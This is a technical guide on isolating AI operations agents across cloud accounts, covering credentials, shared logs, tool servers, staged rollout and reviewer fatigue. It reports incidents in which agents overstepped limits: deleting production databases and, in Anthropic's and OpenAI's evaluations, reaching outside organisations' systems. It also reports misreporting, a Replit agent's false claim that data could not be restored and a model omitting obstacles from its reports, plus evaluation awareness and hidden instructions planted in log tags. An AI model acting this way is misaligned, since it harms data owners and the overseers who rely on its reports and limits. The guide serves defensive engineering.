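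The retailer earlier estimated that Shop's non-production agent could reach a token for the whole organisation in 1% of tasks, which raised the average exposure from 8 to 39. If such a token sits in a file for 90 days (2,160 hours) and the agent finds it at a random moment, a permanent token would always work, but one that expires after an hour would work only once in 2,160 times. The share of tasks with a usable token would fall to about 0.0005%, and the average exposure would return to just over 8.

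This assumes that nothing renews the token. Many command-line tools save fresh credentials to disk whenever the old ones expire, so the file may always contain a working one. Expiry also doesn't stop an agent from using a valid token immediately, and PocketOS lost its production volume in nine seconds.

*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) describes a preview of new AWS identities meant to make short-lived credentials easier to use. They use SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. AWS compares a running program's actual environment with a template before issuing credentials. Programs that used to share a role can then have separate identities, so a break-in at one doesn't automatically expose the others.

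A signed token used as a credential lasts at most one hour. A certificate lasts 12 hours by default, but administrators can reduce this to one. Twelve hours is too long for most agent tasks, so a company should start with one-hour certificates and extend their lifetime only if jobs fail.

Credentials can also last only as long as the task. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their open-source platform of the same name for running agents. The platform creates a network identity when an agent starts and deletes it when the agent stops, which happens by default after five minutes without activity.

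Agyn also keeps passwords and keys away from the model. It runs the agent and its tools in separate containers, and puts a secret only in the container of the tool that needs it. The agent can ask a database tool to run a query but can't read the database password, so it can't print the password in a report or send it to an attacker. Benkovich and Valkov describe the design without testing it against attacks. Separate containers don't stop an agent from misusing a tool, so the password still needs narrow permissions.

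### Production mistaken for a test system

Two database losses a year apart show what can happen when an agent has production credentials during development work.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which lets people create software by describing it. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted the live database during a freeze on changes. It also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent in development had deleted production data. Replit began to give applications separate development and production databases automatically. Masad also announced work on staging environments and a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes.

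Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, but it still had the access to make changes. Replit's main fix removed that access from development work, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

In July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website within ten minutes. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems on its own. Antipov (2026) retells the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

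The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma may need a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved changes. The agent gave it the address of the production database, so Prisma emptied that database and started to rebuild it from an outdated set of changes.

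All 22 tables were affected. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and all its users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the outdated changes didn't include them. The agent stopped and reported what it had done, and the developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources. This account is based on the developer's own post, and neither Anthropic nor the database host has confirmed it the way Masad confirmed the Replit case.

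Antipov recommends separate test databases, read-only access by default, and confirmation before commands that can change or delete data. Confirmation is the weakest of these because the command's name sounds like a harmless comparison, and the person approving it would have to notice that one address in it belonged to production. A read-only credential would have prevented the command from emptying the database's tables.

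A company should therefore keep production credentials out of anywhere a non-production agent works. Each environment should have its own secret store, and the non-production role should have no permission to read the production one. If someone finds a production password in a test file, the company has to cancel it and issue a new one, because copies may remain in backups or in the code's history even after the file is deleted.

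The team should also block network connections from test systems to production databases, so that a password someone overlooks doesn't work from there. It can then send a harmless read request from the agent's workspace and confirm that the connection fails.

### Memory, instructions and histories

Separate credentials don't help much if the agents share a memory. Suppose an attacker writes a false instruction into a test log, and Shop's non-production agent saves it as a lesson about handling database errors. If Shop's production agent uses the same memory, it may later follow that instruction with its own valid credentials, and the request would look like any other from that agent.

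Even legitimate lessons from one segment can cause trouble in another. Restarting a database may be a sensible way to clear stuck connections in staging, but in production it interrupts customers. Each segment therefore needs its own memory and instructions, which Agent Spaces already provide.

The retailer can still share useful knowledge if somebody reviews it first. In Agyn, for example, teams define an agent's instructions, tools and secrets in code, and colleagues review changes before they take effect. Several teams can reuse the same definition, but each running copy keeps its own state. The retailer could review a runbook in the same way and then install it in both Shop and Payments, without copying either agent's memories.

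Investigation histories should be separate as well. AWS's agent keeps a journal of its reasoning and actions that it can't edit, so a hijacked agent can't erase evidence from it. The accounts' own logs are still needed. AWS re:Post warns that AWS's audit log gives limited visibility of what the agent does in connected accounts, and suggests also collecting the events that AWS sends when an investigation changes status. Security staff will sometimes need to search all six histories after an incident, so the retailer can copy them to an archive that those staff can read but none of the agents can.

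## Finding and closing the connections that remain between segments

Even with separate roles, secrets and memories, the retailer's six agents can affect one another through the systems they share. An attacker in Shop's test account who can't get into Payments may still be able to change something that Payments later reads, installs or restores.

### Where separate segments rejoin

| Shared service | How it can join segments | What the company can do |
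|---|---|---|
| Central logs | One agent reads what every account has written | Give each segment only the logs it needs |
| Network hub | A new route opens a path between accounts | Let several segments read it, but only one propose changes |
| Deployment pipeline | It installs software in every account | Use a different role for each environment and require approval for production |
| Package store | One segment publishes code that another installs | Separate publishing from installing |
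| Backups | Live data ends up in a test account | Keep agents out of the backup account and clean data before restoring it |
| Integrations registered for a whole account | One token covers several segments | Register them separately |
| Custom tool servers | The server acts for any segment with its own permissions | Run one for each segment |

Read access to the network hub is worth sharing, because many of Shop's incidents begin there, but changes to the hub need more care. In Classmethod's test, AWS's agent restored an application's internet connection by adding a route. A similar change in the hub could give Shop's servers a path to Payments' database, and a person approving an urgent repair might not notice where the route leads. AWS's agent can make changes only in accounts where the customer has set up an action role for it, so the retailer can give only Platform's agent an action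 role in the network account.

The deployment pipeline is harder to contain, because an agent that can edit the code the pipeline releases can change production without a production role. In November 2026, AWS expanded the actions its agent can take in five outside services, including the code hosts GitHub and GitLab. The retailer can let a non-production agent propose code, provided the pipeline won't release it to production until someone outside the segment has approved it. Giving staging and production jobs separate pipeline roles also helps, because a staging job then can't deploy to production even if an agent rewrites the job's instructions.

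Package registries hold the software components that programs install. AWS's agent can run code in an isolated Linux environment called Sandbox, and customers choose whether it gets Python and JavaScript packages from AWS's registry, their own registry, or neither. Sandbox automatically allows network connections to the chosen registry. AWS's *Connecting to privately hosted tools* also describes a private connection that can give the agent access to a company's internal registry. If Shop's test agent could publish there and Payments installed the latest version automatically, code from a test account would soon run in Payments production. Agents should therefore have permission only to download packages, and production should install only versions that someone has reviewed.

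Backups can connect segments in two ways. PocketOS lost the backups it controlled because the token used to delete its database also covered them, so backups belong in an account that no agent can enter. Developers also restore production backups into staging to test with realistic data, which would let Shop's non-production agent read real customers' records even though its role had not changed.

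### Whether reading everyone's logs is safe

In the AWS re:Post article on multi-account deployment, Lokesh Gupta recommends adding the network hub and the central log archive to every business unit's Agent Space. Gupta writes, "This is NOT a security concern because the DevOps Agent role is read-only."

An agent that can only read the logs can't erase them, and many companies also block writes to the archive with an organisation-wide policy. But the archive contains audit events, configuration history and network records from every account, so the agent can trace activity in accounts where it has no role. Gupta lists this as an advantage. For a company that has just divided its agents into segments, it means that agents in each segment can again see into all the others.

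Counting resources understates the problem. Adding the log store would raise the number of important resources Shop production's agent can read from 17 to only 18, but it would give the agent records from all ten accounts. Gupta's sample role doesn't narrow this access, since it covers every log group.

An agent can also search such an archive quickly. In July 2026, Classmethod asked AWS's agent to count recent events in a table of audit logs. The agent found the table and started a query that scanned about 6.25 GB. The query failed only at the last step, because the agent couldn't write the result to storage. Classmethod had given the agent's role administrator rights for the test, so a normal role might have stopped the query sooner. Still, a missing write permission is a poor safeguard for confidential logs, and Classmethod suggests using Sandbox for such queries instead.

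An agent may read credentials that let it do more than read. If a program has logged a working password, a coding agent with a shell can use it immediately, as the PocketOS agent did with a token from a file. AWS's agent has fewer ways to use a password, but it could repeat the password in a report that everyone in the Agent Space can open.

Logs also expose the agents that read them to text written by other people. An attacker who takes over a developer's login in Shop's development account could create a storage bucket with a tag containing instructions for an AI agent. The audit log would record the tag, and the central archive would receive a copy. In the retailer's design, only Platform's agent reads that archive. Under Gupta's recommendation, the three production agents, which together work on all 28 production resources, would read it too.

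If each of the four agents independently had a 1% chance of obeying the text, the chance that at least one obeyed would be 3.9% (1 − 0.99^4), up from 1% with a single reader. The true increase could be smaller, because the agents probably run on the same model and may well be fooled by the same text. The larger concern is what the attacker might now reach, because a tag in a test account could influence an agent with access to customers' payments.

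### AWS's safeguards against hostile log entries

AWS says its agent routinely reads data such as logs and resource tags, and describes four safeguards against instructions hidden in that data.

One defense is a set of classifiers, programs that try to detect hostile instructions before they affect the agent. These should stop some attacks, but AWS gives no detection rate. Another is the account boundary. It works even when the model has been fooled, but it can't keep Payments' log entries from Shop's agent if the customer has put the shared archive inside the boundary. The agent's journal, which it can't edit, helps investigators after an attack but doesn't prevent one.

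The last safeguard is the agent's limited ability to make changes. When AWS wrote this description, before August 2026, the agent's built-in tools couldn't alter resources, except to open tickets and support cases. A ticket can disclose text from a log to people outside the segment. Customers can now also turn on approved changes, so whether the agent is read-only depends on their settings. Gupta's article still describes an agent that writes repair plans but never carries them out.

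AWS also makes customers responsible for connecting only data sources whose contents they trust. A central archive can hardly meet that condition, because it collects records from test accounts and often from servers that anyone on the internet can contact. AWS's security guidance is therefore more cautious than Gupta's article, and a company should follow the guidance. Read-only access stops the agent from changing the logs, but it doesn't stop Shop's users from reaching Payments' data or protect Shop's agent from people who can write to the logs.

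The retailer can still give its production agents the records they need. In the checkout example from Gupta's article, the useful entry in the central archive recorded one command in the network account. The retailer can copy that account's change records to a separate log group and let the three production agents read only that group. The agents would then see who changed a route and when, but not what Payments or the test accounts had logged. If an investigation needs more, Platform's agent can search the archive and pass on the relevant times and error codes.

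Someone has to maintain this filter, and it may leave out the one record that explains an unusual fault. Someone must also check the copied records for hostile text, because people who can change the network can choose the names and tags that appear in them. But far fewer people can write to the network account than to the ten accounts together.

### Integrations and tool servers

If the retailer hosted all six Agent Spaces in one account, they would share one GitHub token, and only the settings of each Agent Space would keep Shop's agent from reaching Payments' code. Using six host accounts would separate the tokens completely, but the retailer would have to register and renew every integration six times.

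A reasonable compromise is five host accounts, with one shared by the two non-production Agent Spaces and one for each of the other four. The shared account should hold tokens for test tools only. The retailer should also limit each token on GitHub by choosing which repositories the connection covers. Otherwise, each of the five tokens could read all the company's code.

Custom tool servers need the same treatment. These are programs that a customer connects to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. According to AWS's *Connecting MCP Servers*, a customer registers a server once for the host account, and each Agent Space can then use all of the server's tools or only a selected set. AWS advises limiting both the tools and the server's credentials to read operations.

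Restricting which tools an agent can use doesn't limit what each tool can reach. Suppose the retailer builds one server with a tool called `lookup_order` and gives the server a password for both Shop's and Payments' order databases. Shop's Agent Space allows the tool so that the agent can check failed orders. When Shop's agent requests a Payments record, the server fetches it with the server's own password. Payments' accounts never check the agent's role because the request comes from the server.

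A request to the server may not identify the segment it came from. If the server uses AWS's method of signing requests, the agent assumes a role in the customer's account to call it. AWS's sample trust policy for that role accepts the agent service's registrations anywhere in the host account and doesn't name a particular Agent Space. The policy keeps out other AWS customers, but not the retailer's other segments.

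The retailer should run a separate copy of the server for each segment, with a database password that works only in that segment. If a single server relied on a check to keep the segments apart, a mistake in that check would open both databases. Two copies of `lookup_order` take little more work to maintain than one if they share the same code.

Engineers' own assistants can connect segments too. *Call AWS DevOps Agent from Kiro and Claude Code over MCP*, an article on AWS re:Post, explains how to connect a coding assistant to an Agent Space with an access token. The token works for only one Agent Space and expires after 1 to 60 days. It can also be limited to viewing and restricted to certain network addresses. Account credentials are riskier because they can let one assistant query several Agent Spaces, as in the multi-space instructions on skills.sh. That assistant could copy a finding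 from Payments into a question to Shop. The retailer should issue single-space tokens by default and keep account credentials for the few people who investigate across segments.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, sold by the software company Salesloft. Customers connected it to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. Drift stored an OAuth token for each connection.

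Google's threat intelligence group describes the theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems. They then searched the data for further credentials, including AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

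Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that his group knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", though the attackers may not have taken data from all of them. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also quotes Tyler McLellan, another Google analyst, who said that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had since confirmed that the attackers took customers' tokens from Drift's AWS environment.

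The 700 companies had separate Salesforce systems, and most of them probably had nothing to do with one another. But they had all given a token to the same supplier, Drift, so whoever controlled Drift's token store could enter all of those systems. In effect, Drift was a global workspace that spanned its customers. None of these reports suggests that the chat agent itself did anything wrong.

The damage also spread beyond the first connection investigators examined. Salesloft initially said that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. The harm was limited because the attackers could reach only mailboxes that someone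 had specifically connected to Drift.

Separate tokens for Shop and Payments would not fully protect the retailer from a theft like this, because an attacker can take both if one supplier stores them. Separate tokens would still limit what each one opens and let the retailer cancel one without stopping the other unit's work. Short expiry times also help less than they seem to, because integrations often hold a second token that renews the first. Salesloft and Salesforce had to cancel both kinds of token.

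For Payments, the retailer should avoid suppliers that also hold Shop's tokens if it has a practical alternative. It should give any shared suppliers it keeps as little data as possible. It should also search its support cases for passwords and keys, because a customer or engineer may have pasted one there years ago, and the Drift attackers were looking for them.

### When a test environment is not isolated

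Companies often relax the rules for test systems because those systems contain little of value. The retailer's non-production agents, for example, have exposure figures of only 8 or 6 units. But those figures cover only the retailer's own resources, and a test agent that can reach the internet can also harm other organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had run the models without some of the safeguards it applies to released models, in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts described each environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither company knew.

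Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and traced the three incidents to six of them. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. By 30 July it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

A later assessment by Anthropic adds a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe.

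Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. It later found that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In repeat runs, making the situation clearer did not meaningfully change the behaviour of one model, Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

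It is risky to rely on a prompt that describes the environment, because an agent told it is working in staging may treat a production database as part of staging. The PocketOS agent seems to have made a similar assumption about a volume. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims that may turn out to be false. That wording is better, but only a closed network would have stopped a model that ignored it. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

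In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules for partners add several more.

- Test environments have no internet access by default. The only permitted outside connection is to the model itself, and its keys stay outside the environment.
- Partners verify this configuration before every evaluation.
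- Before the main test, the model tries to find a way out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Partners check that the task is possible, because agents often look for other routes when their intended target is unavailable.
- A monitor watches the model's actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes outside the permitted scope.

In its own tests, Anthropic also uses a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the environment before they run. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are less dependable because that reasoning can mislead them, whereas it doesn't affect a record of network connections. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

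According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's models also left a test environment meant to contain them in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warning signs.

The easiest lesson for the retailer to apply is to test the environment before studying the agent. A random sample of 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Trying to open an outside web page from one of the misconfigured environments would probably have revealed the problem at once.

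### A test of the boundaries

The retailer can test its segments in six steps.

1. Ask each agent to read a harmless marked setting in all ten accounts, including those it shouldn't be able to enter.
2. Ask it to add a harmless label to a test resource in every account where it isn't supposed to make changes. The tester approves the request, to find out whether the account refuses it.
3. From each place where an agent can run code, try to connect to an outside server that the company controls, and to a database in another segment.
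4. Plant decoy credentials, which open nothing and raise an alarm when anyone uses them.
5. Compare every role, tool and integration with the approved template.
6. Repeat the tests after every change to an account, role, tool or supplier.

The tester needs the actual response from the account. If the agent replies that it isn't allowed to read Payments, the model may have declined to try, and it might try another time. Classmethod's test request is a useful example because it asked the agent for the exact error message and the name of the refused operation. The tester should then look for the refusal in the target account's log. If there is no entry, the request never arrived and the boundary remains untested. In that case, an engineer can repeat the request from a temporary role with the same permissions as the agent.

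These requests are harmless enough to run on the live segments, but simulated attacks are not. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* warns that an agent under test may really send an email or change memory when a hostile prompt tells it to. AWS recommends a separate copy of the agent with its own memory, tools and credentials, and a written list of what the test may touch. Tests that plant instructions in log entries belong in such a copy. Testing the copy can't prove that the live roles are correct, so the retailer needs both kinds of test.

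Each location should have a different decoy. The retailer might put one AWS key in a file in Shop staging, another in Payments' logs and a third in an old support case. If the key in Payments' logs set off an alarm, the retailer would know the leak began there, and the details of the request may show who used the key. A decoy key in a support case might have warned a Drift customer, if the thieves had tried it. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence, because an agent can read a key without using it. To detect reading, the tester can add a distinctive made-up customer name to Payments' logs and search Shop's reports and memories for it.

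Companies have to compare permissions often, because AWS changes them too. Classmethod lists nine versions of the standard policy for AWS's agent between 26 March and 2 July 2026, or about one every 12 days. By the end of July, customers could also give the agent permission to read individual DynamoDB records. In the earlier example, AWS's ceiling blocked Shop's agent from reading a customer's order, but the same request might now succeed if the agent's role includes that permission. A company that last tested this in the spring would be relying on an old result.

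The comparison should also cover settings outside the roles. One administrator could undo the entire division by connecting the whole organisation to a single Agent Space. Someone could allow every tool on a server, switch Sandbox to a different package registry, or link two Agent Spaces. The retailer can record these settings in code and have a program report any differences daily.

### Results to expect at the retailer

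With six segments and ten accounts, the retailer has 60 combinations to check. Its design allows an agent to read in 16 of them, one for each role, and to propose changes in 10. Each account should block everything else.

| Test | Attempts | Expected result |
|---|---:|---|
| Read in an account the segment may enter | 16 | All succeed |
| Read in any other account | 44 | All refused |
| Make a change where the segment doesn't work | 50 | All refused |
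| Connect to an unapproved outside server, once from each segment | 6 | All fail |

The 16 permitted reads are included partly to check that the test itself works. If a set-up mistake blocked every request, the other three rows would still appear to pass, but the permitted reads would fail. These reads also show whether one segment's deployment has overwritten another's role in the network or pipeline account.

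The tester can also count the agents' read roles. There should be four in the network account, four in the pipeline account, and one in each of the other eight. A fifth in the network account would mean that somebody has connected another Agent Space or forgotten to remove an old one.

Some connections will remain, and the retailer should record them as known exceptions. Shop's agent may still see Payments' routes in the network account, and the link between the two production Agent Spaces lets findings pass between them. The retailer can use the made-up customer name to test that link. A failed payment's time and error code should reach Shop, but the name should not. If the name arrives, the retailer should suspend the link until it has removed personal data from the logs.

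If Shop's non-production agent unexpectedly manages to contact the outside server, the retailer should stop the agent, close the route and cancel any credentials the agent could have sent out. It should then search the network records for earlier connections, starting from the date the route opened, since an agent may have used it long before the test.

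## Moving from non-production to production in stages

The isolation tests show which systems each of the retailer's agents can reach, but not how well an agent works or how much the company should let it do. A company can find that out by first giving the agent read access to test systems, then adding one kind of access at a time.

### Five stages

| Stage | Access added | Who approves changes | New harm |
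|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read in non-production | Logs, metrics and settings of test systems | No changes to approve | Exposure of passwords or real data left in test systems |
| 2. Act in non-production | Changes to test systems | A developer, or nobody | Broken test systems, and damage through forgotten links to production |
| 3. Read in production | Live logs, metrics and settings | No changes to approve | Exposure of customers' data, and wrong diagnoses during real outages |
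| 4. Act in production with approval | Changes to named live resources | The on-call engineer, each time | An outage or data loss that a person approved |
| 5. Act alone in production | A short list of reversible changes | The service's owner, once, when agreeing the list | A harmful change that repeats before anyone notices |

When an agent moves from acting in staging to reading in production, it can no longer change anything, but it gains access to customers' data. Months of good repairs in staging are no evidence that it won't paste a customer's address into a report. A company whose live logs contain no personal data or secrets could reasonably let the agent read in production before it acts in staging, though few companies can be sure their logs are free of both.

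Someone also has to approve each move to a new stage, using criteria the company set in advance. The owner of the affected service is a better approver than the team running the rollout, because the owner's engineers will have to repair any damage.

### Permission and approval on Azure

Azure SRE Agent has a run mode, separate from its Reader and Privileged permission levels, that determines whether it must ask before acting. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and then reports it. The agent can make a change without approval only if both its permission level and its run mode allow it.

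| When the agent wants to make a change | Review | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader** | Asks to borrow an administrator's permissions | Asks to borrow an administrator's permissions |
| **Privileged** | Asks for consent, then uses its own permissions | Acts immediately |

The two settings protect against different mistakes. If someone accidentally switches a production task to Autonomous, a Reader agent still can't change anything on its own. If someone gives the agent too many permissions, Review still requires a person to approve its actions.

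The defaults make the first of these mistakes easy. The agent starts in Review mode, but each new incident response plan or scheduled task starts in Autonomous mode, and the agent's mode applies only to plans and tasks that have no mode set. A team that writes a production response plan for a Privileged agent without changing the default has skipped the approval stage.

Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for incidents in staging and development. It also suggests Autonomous for daily health checks and cost reports. On permissions, Microsoft advises starting with Reader and granting Privileged once the customer trusts the agent's behaviour. The five stages would translate into these settings, with separate agents for production and non-production:

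| Stage | Permission | Run mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read in non-production | Reader | Review |
| Act in non-production | Privileged | Autonomous |
| Read in production | Reader | Review |
| Act in production with approval | Custom role for the chosen resources | Review |
| Act alone in production | Custom role for the listed actions | Autonomous, for selected response plans |

An agent in the reading stages can still take some actions. Administrators have to refuse a Reader agent's requests to borrow their permissions, or the approval stage begins early. The Approve and Deny buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval, so an agent that can only read production could still post customers' details to a chat channel. Microsoft offers hooks and tool access policies to control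 such actions, and a company should set these up before the agent reads any live data.

### Is scope a two-way door?

Microsoft's advice is mostly about how much an agent may do, whereas AWS's is about how much it can see. AWS tells customers to start with a focused scope and run a test investigation, such as one into slow checkout responses. The team watches which resources the agent queries and whether it finds the cause. The team then adds accounts if the agent lacked context, adds monitoring tools if data was missing, and narrows the scope if performance gets worse.

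A company needs both kinds of advice but should follow them one at a time. If an agent gains a new account and a new power in the same week and then makes a bad repair, the team will struggle to tell which change caused it.

AWS's rule also favors expanding the agent's scope, because almost any investigation could use more context and the only reason AWS gives for narrowing the scope is poor performance. A stricter rule would require the team, before adding an account, to name an investigation that failed because the agent couldn't read that account.

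AWS recommends this trial and error because it considers scope a "two-way door" decision, meaning one that can be reversed. A team can change the scope setting back, but it can't always undo what happened while the setting was in effect. Revoking the stolen Drift tokens did not retrieve the data that attackers had already taken, and cancelling PocketOS's token after the deletion would not have restored the volume.

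How much a company can undo depends on what the agent did with its access. An engineer can usually restore a changed setting if someone recorded the old value. A deletion is reversible only if a working backup exists, and nobody can undo a disclosure. So reading production data is harder to reverse than changing a staging server. AWS's description fits an account whose contents the company could accept losing or making public. For any other account, the company should treat adding it as permanent and first check the logs for personal data and passwords.

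### What success in non-production can't show

AWS's *It passed every check and still broke production* describes three releases at a composite bank, based on patterns at several financial companies. The first release used a trial version of an operating system instead of the approved one, and a library mismatch then stopped a tool from connecting to its database. The second sent database traffic over a route that worked in staging but not in the target environment. The third gave a role far more permission than it needed, but caused no failure, so nobody noticed until the security lead read the change weeks later.

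An agent could propose any of these changes after a perfect record in staging. The excess permission is the most worrying, because a test of whether the service works will pass more easily when a role has more access than it needs.

Data and traffic also differ between environments. In Microsoft's training module *Configure multi-environment agent deployment strategies*, development uses synthetic data, staging uses anonymised production data, and only production has live customers, so an agent's handling of real customer records is untested until production. Staging also rarely gets traffic like a sale-day rush, so an agent may learn there that restarting a service is harmless, when the same restart in production would drop thousands of orders.

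The module's sample configuration uses GPT-4o-mini in development and GPT-4o in staging and production. Both models are old now, but companies will probably keep using cheaper models in development to save money. This makes sense for testing the software around an agent, but the development results then come from an agent that will never run in production. A company should use the production model, instructions and tools in at least the last weeks of non-production work, and repeat some of that work when any of them changes.

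An agent can go through staging without encountering rare faults. If one in 200 incidents is of a particular dangerous kind, an agent that handles 40 incidents in staging has an 82% chance of never encountering that kind there. It helps if engineers cause known faults deliberately, but they can't rehearse faults that nobody has thought of.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes one form of it as a model acting more aligned because it knows it is in an alignment test.

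GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report, that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is a good reason to judge an agent by the accounts' logs and not by its own summaries. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often understood when it was being tested.

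These findings come from laboratories' tests of their models, so they don't establish that an operations agent treats a staging account as a test. But staging has many clues that it isn't production. Microsoft's training module, for example, puts the environment's name in every resource name so that people don't change production by accident. Removing those names would make staging more realistic, but people and agents would be more likely to confuse the two environments. The names are therefore worth keeping, even though they make an agent's behavior in staging weaker evidence of how it will behave in production. Models can also mistake real systems for tests. Anthropic found that its models explained away signs that the systems they were attacking were real.

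In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Good results in non-production are a reason to give an agent read access to production, but they are weak evidence that it can safely act there. Better evidence comes from the read-only stage in production, where the agent diagnoses real incidents and writes down the repair it would make. Engineers fix each problem independently, then compare their repair with the agent's.

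### Approval by habit

When an agent acts with approval, safety depends on how well people review its requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is little evidence of careless review.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

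Anthropic was arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so engineers protecting their own production system should do better. But even if those engineers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would miss more than half. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

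Developers' care in reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to carry over to approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to review requests less closely and didn't make up for it with more safeguards. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

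Microsoft suggests watching the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks and then switching the patterns "you consistently approve" to Autonomous mode. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Microsoft's rule would therefore move an agent to Autonomous mode fastest when its approver paid the least attention.

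The company should check whether each approved change fixed the fault and whether anyone had to undo it. An engineer who didn't approve the changes can review a sample, including some that seemed to go well.

It also helps to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that people will read each request if they get five but will approve without reading by the three-hundredth, so asking about everything can be less safe. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste, but the gap suggests that people engage more when they can see a whole repair.

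A request for approval to act in production should name the environment and resource, and state the expected effect and how to undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the approval request gave a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

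Writing rules in advance doesn't help if the rules only postpone the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Those who judged each action separately approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond the original request. Another group could set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved even more of the excess actions. A list of rules for the last stage should therefore mark each action as allowed or forbidden.

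A company can test whether its approvers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. The retailer could occasionally send its on-call engineers a fake request that names the wrong database, and discard it whether or not they approve it. It should also limit how many requests an agent can send in an hour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

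### Rehearsing rollback

Before a company lets an agent take an action on its own, someone should have reversed that action and shown that the company can restore the previous state within a set time, without losing or exposing data in the meantime.

Adding a server usually passes this test. A restart can't be undone, but its effect ends by itself, and Microsoft's sample request lists 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Going back to an earlier release passes only if the newer one didn't change the database's structure. Opening a firewall rule fails because data may leave while it is open.

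A rehearsal could go like this:

1. Record the current state in staging, then have the agent carry out the action.
2. Switch the agent off, in case it is the cause of the next real fault.
3. Ask an engineer who didn't prepare the test to undo the action from the written instructions, and time it.
4. Compare the result with the recorded state, including the data.
5. Repeat the exercise in production at a quiet hour, with a change that customers won't notice.

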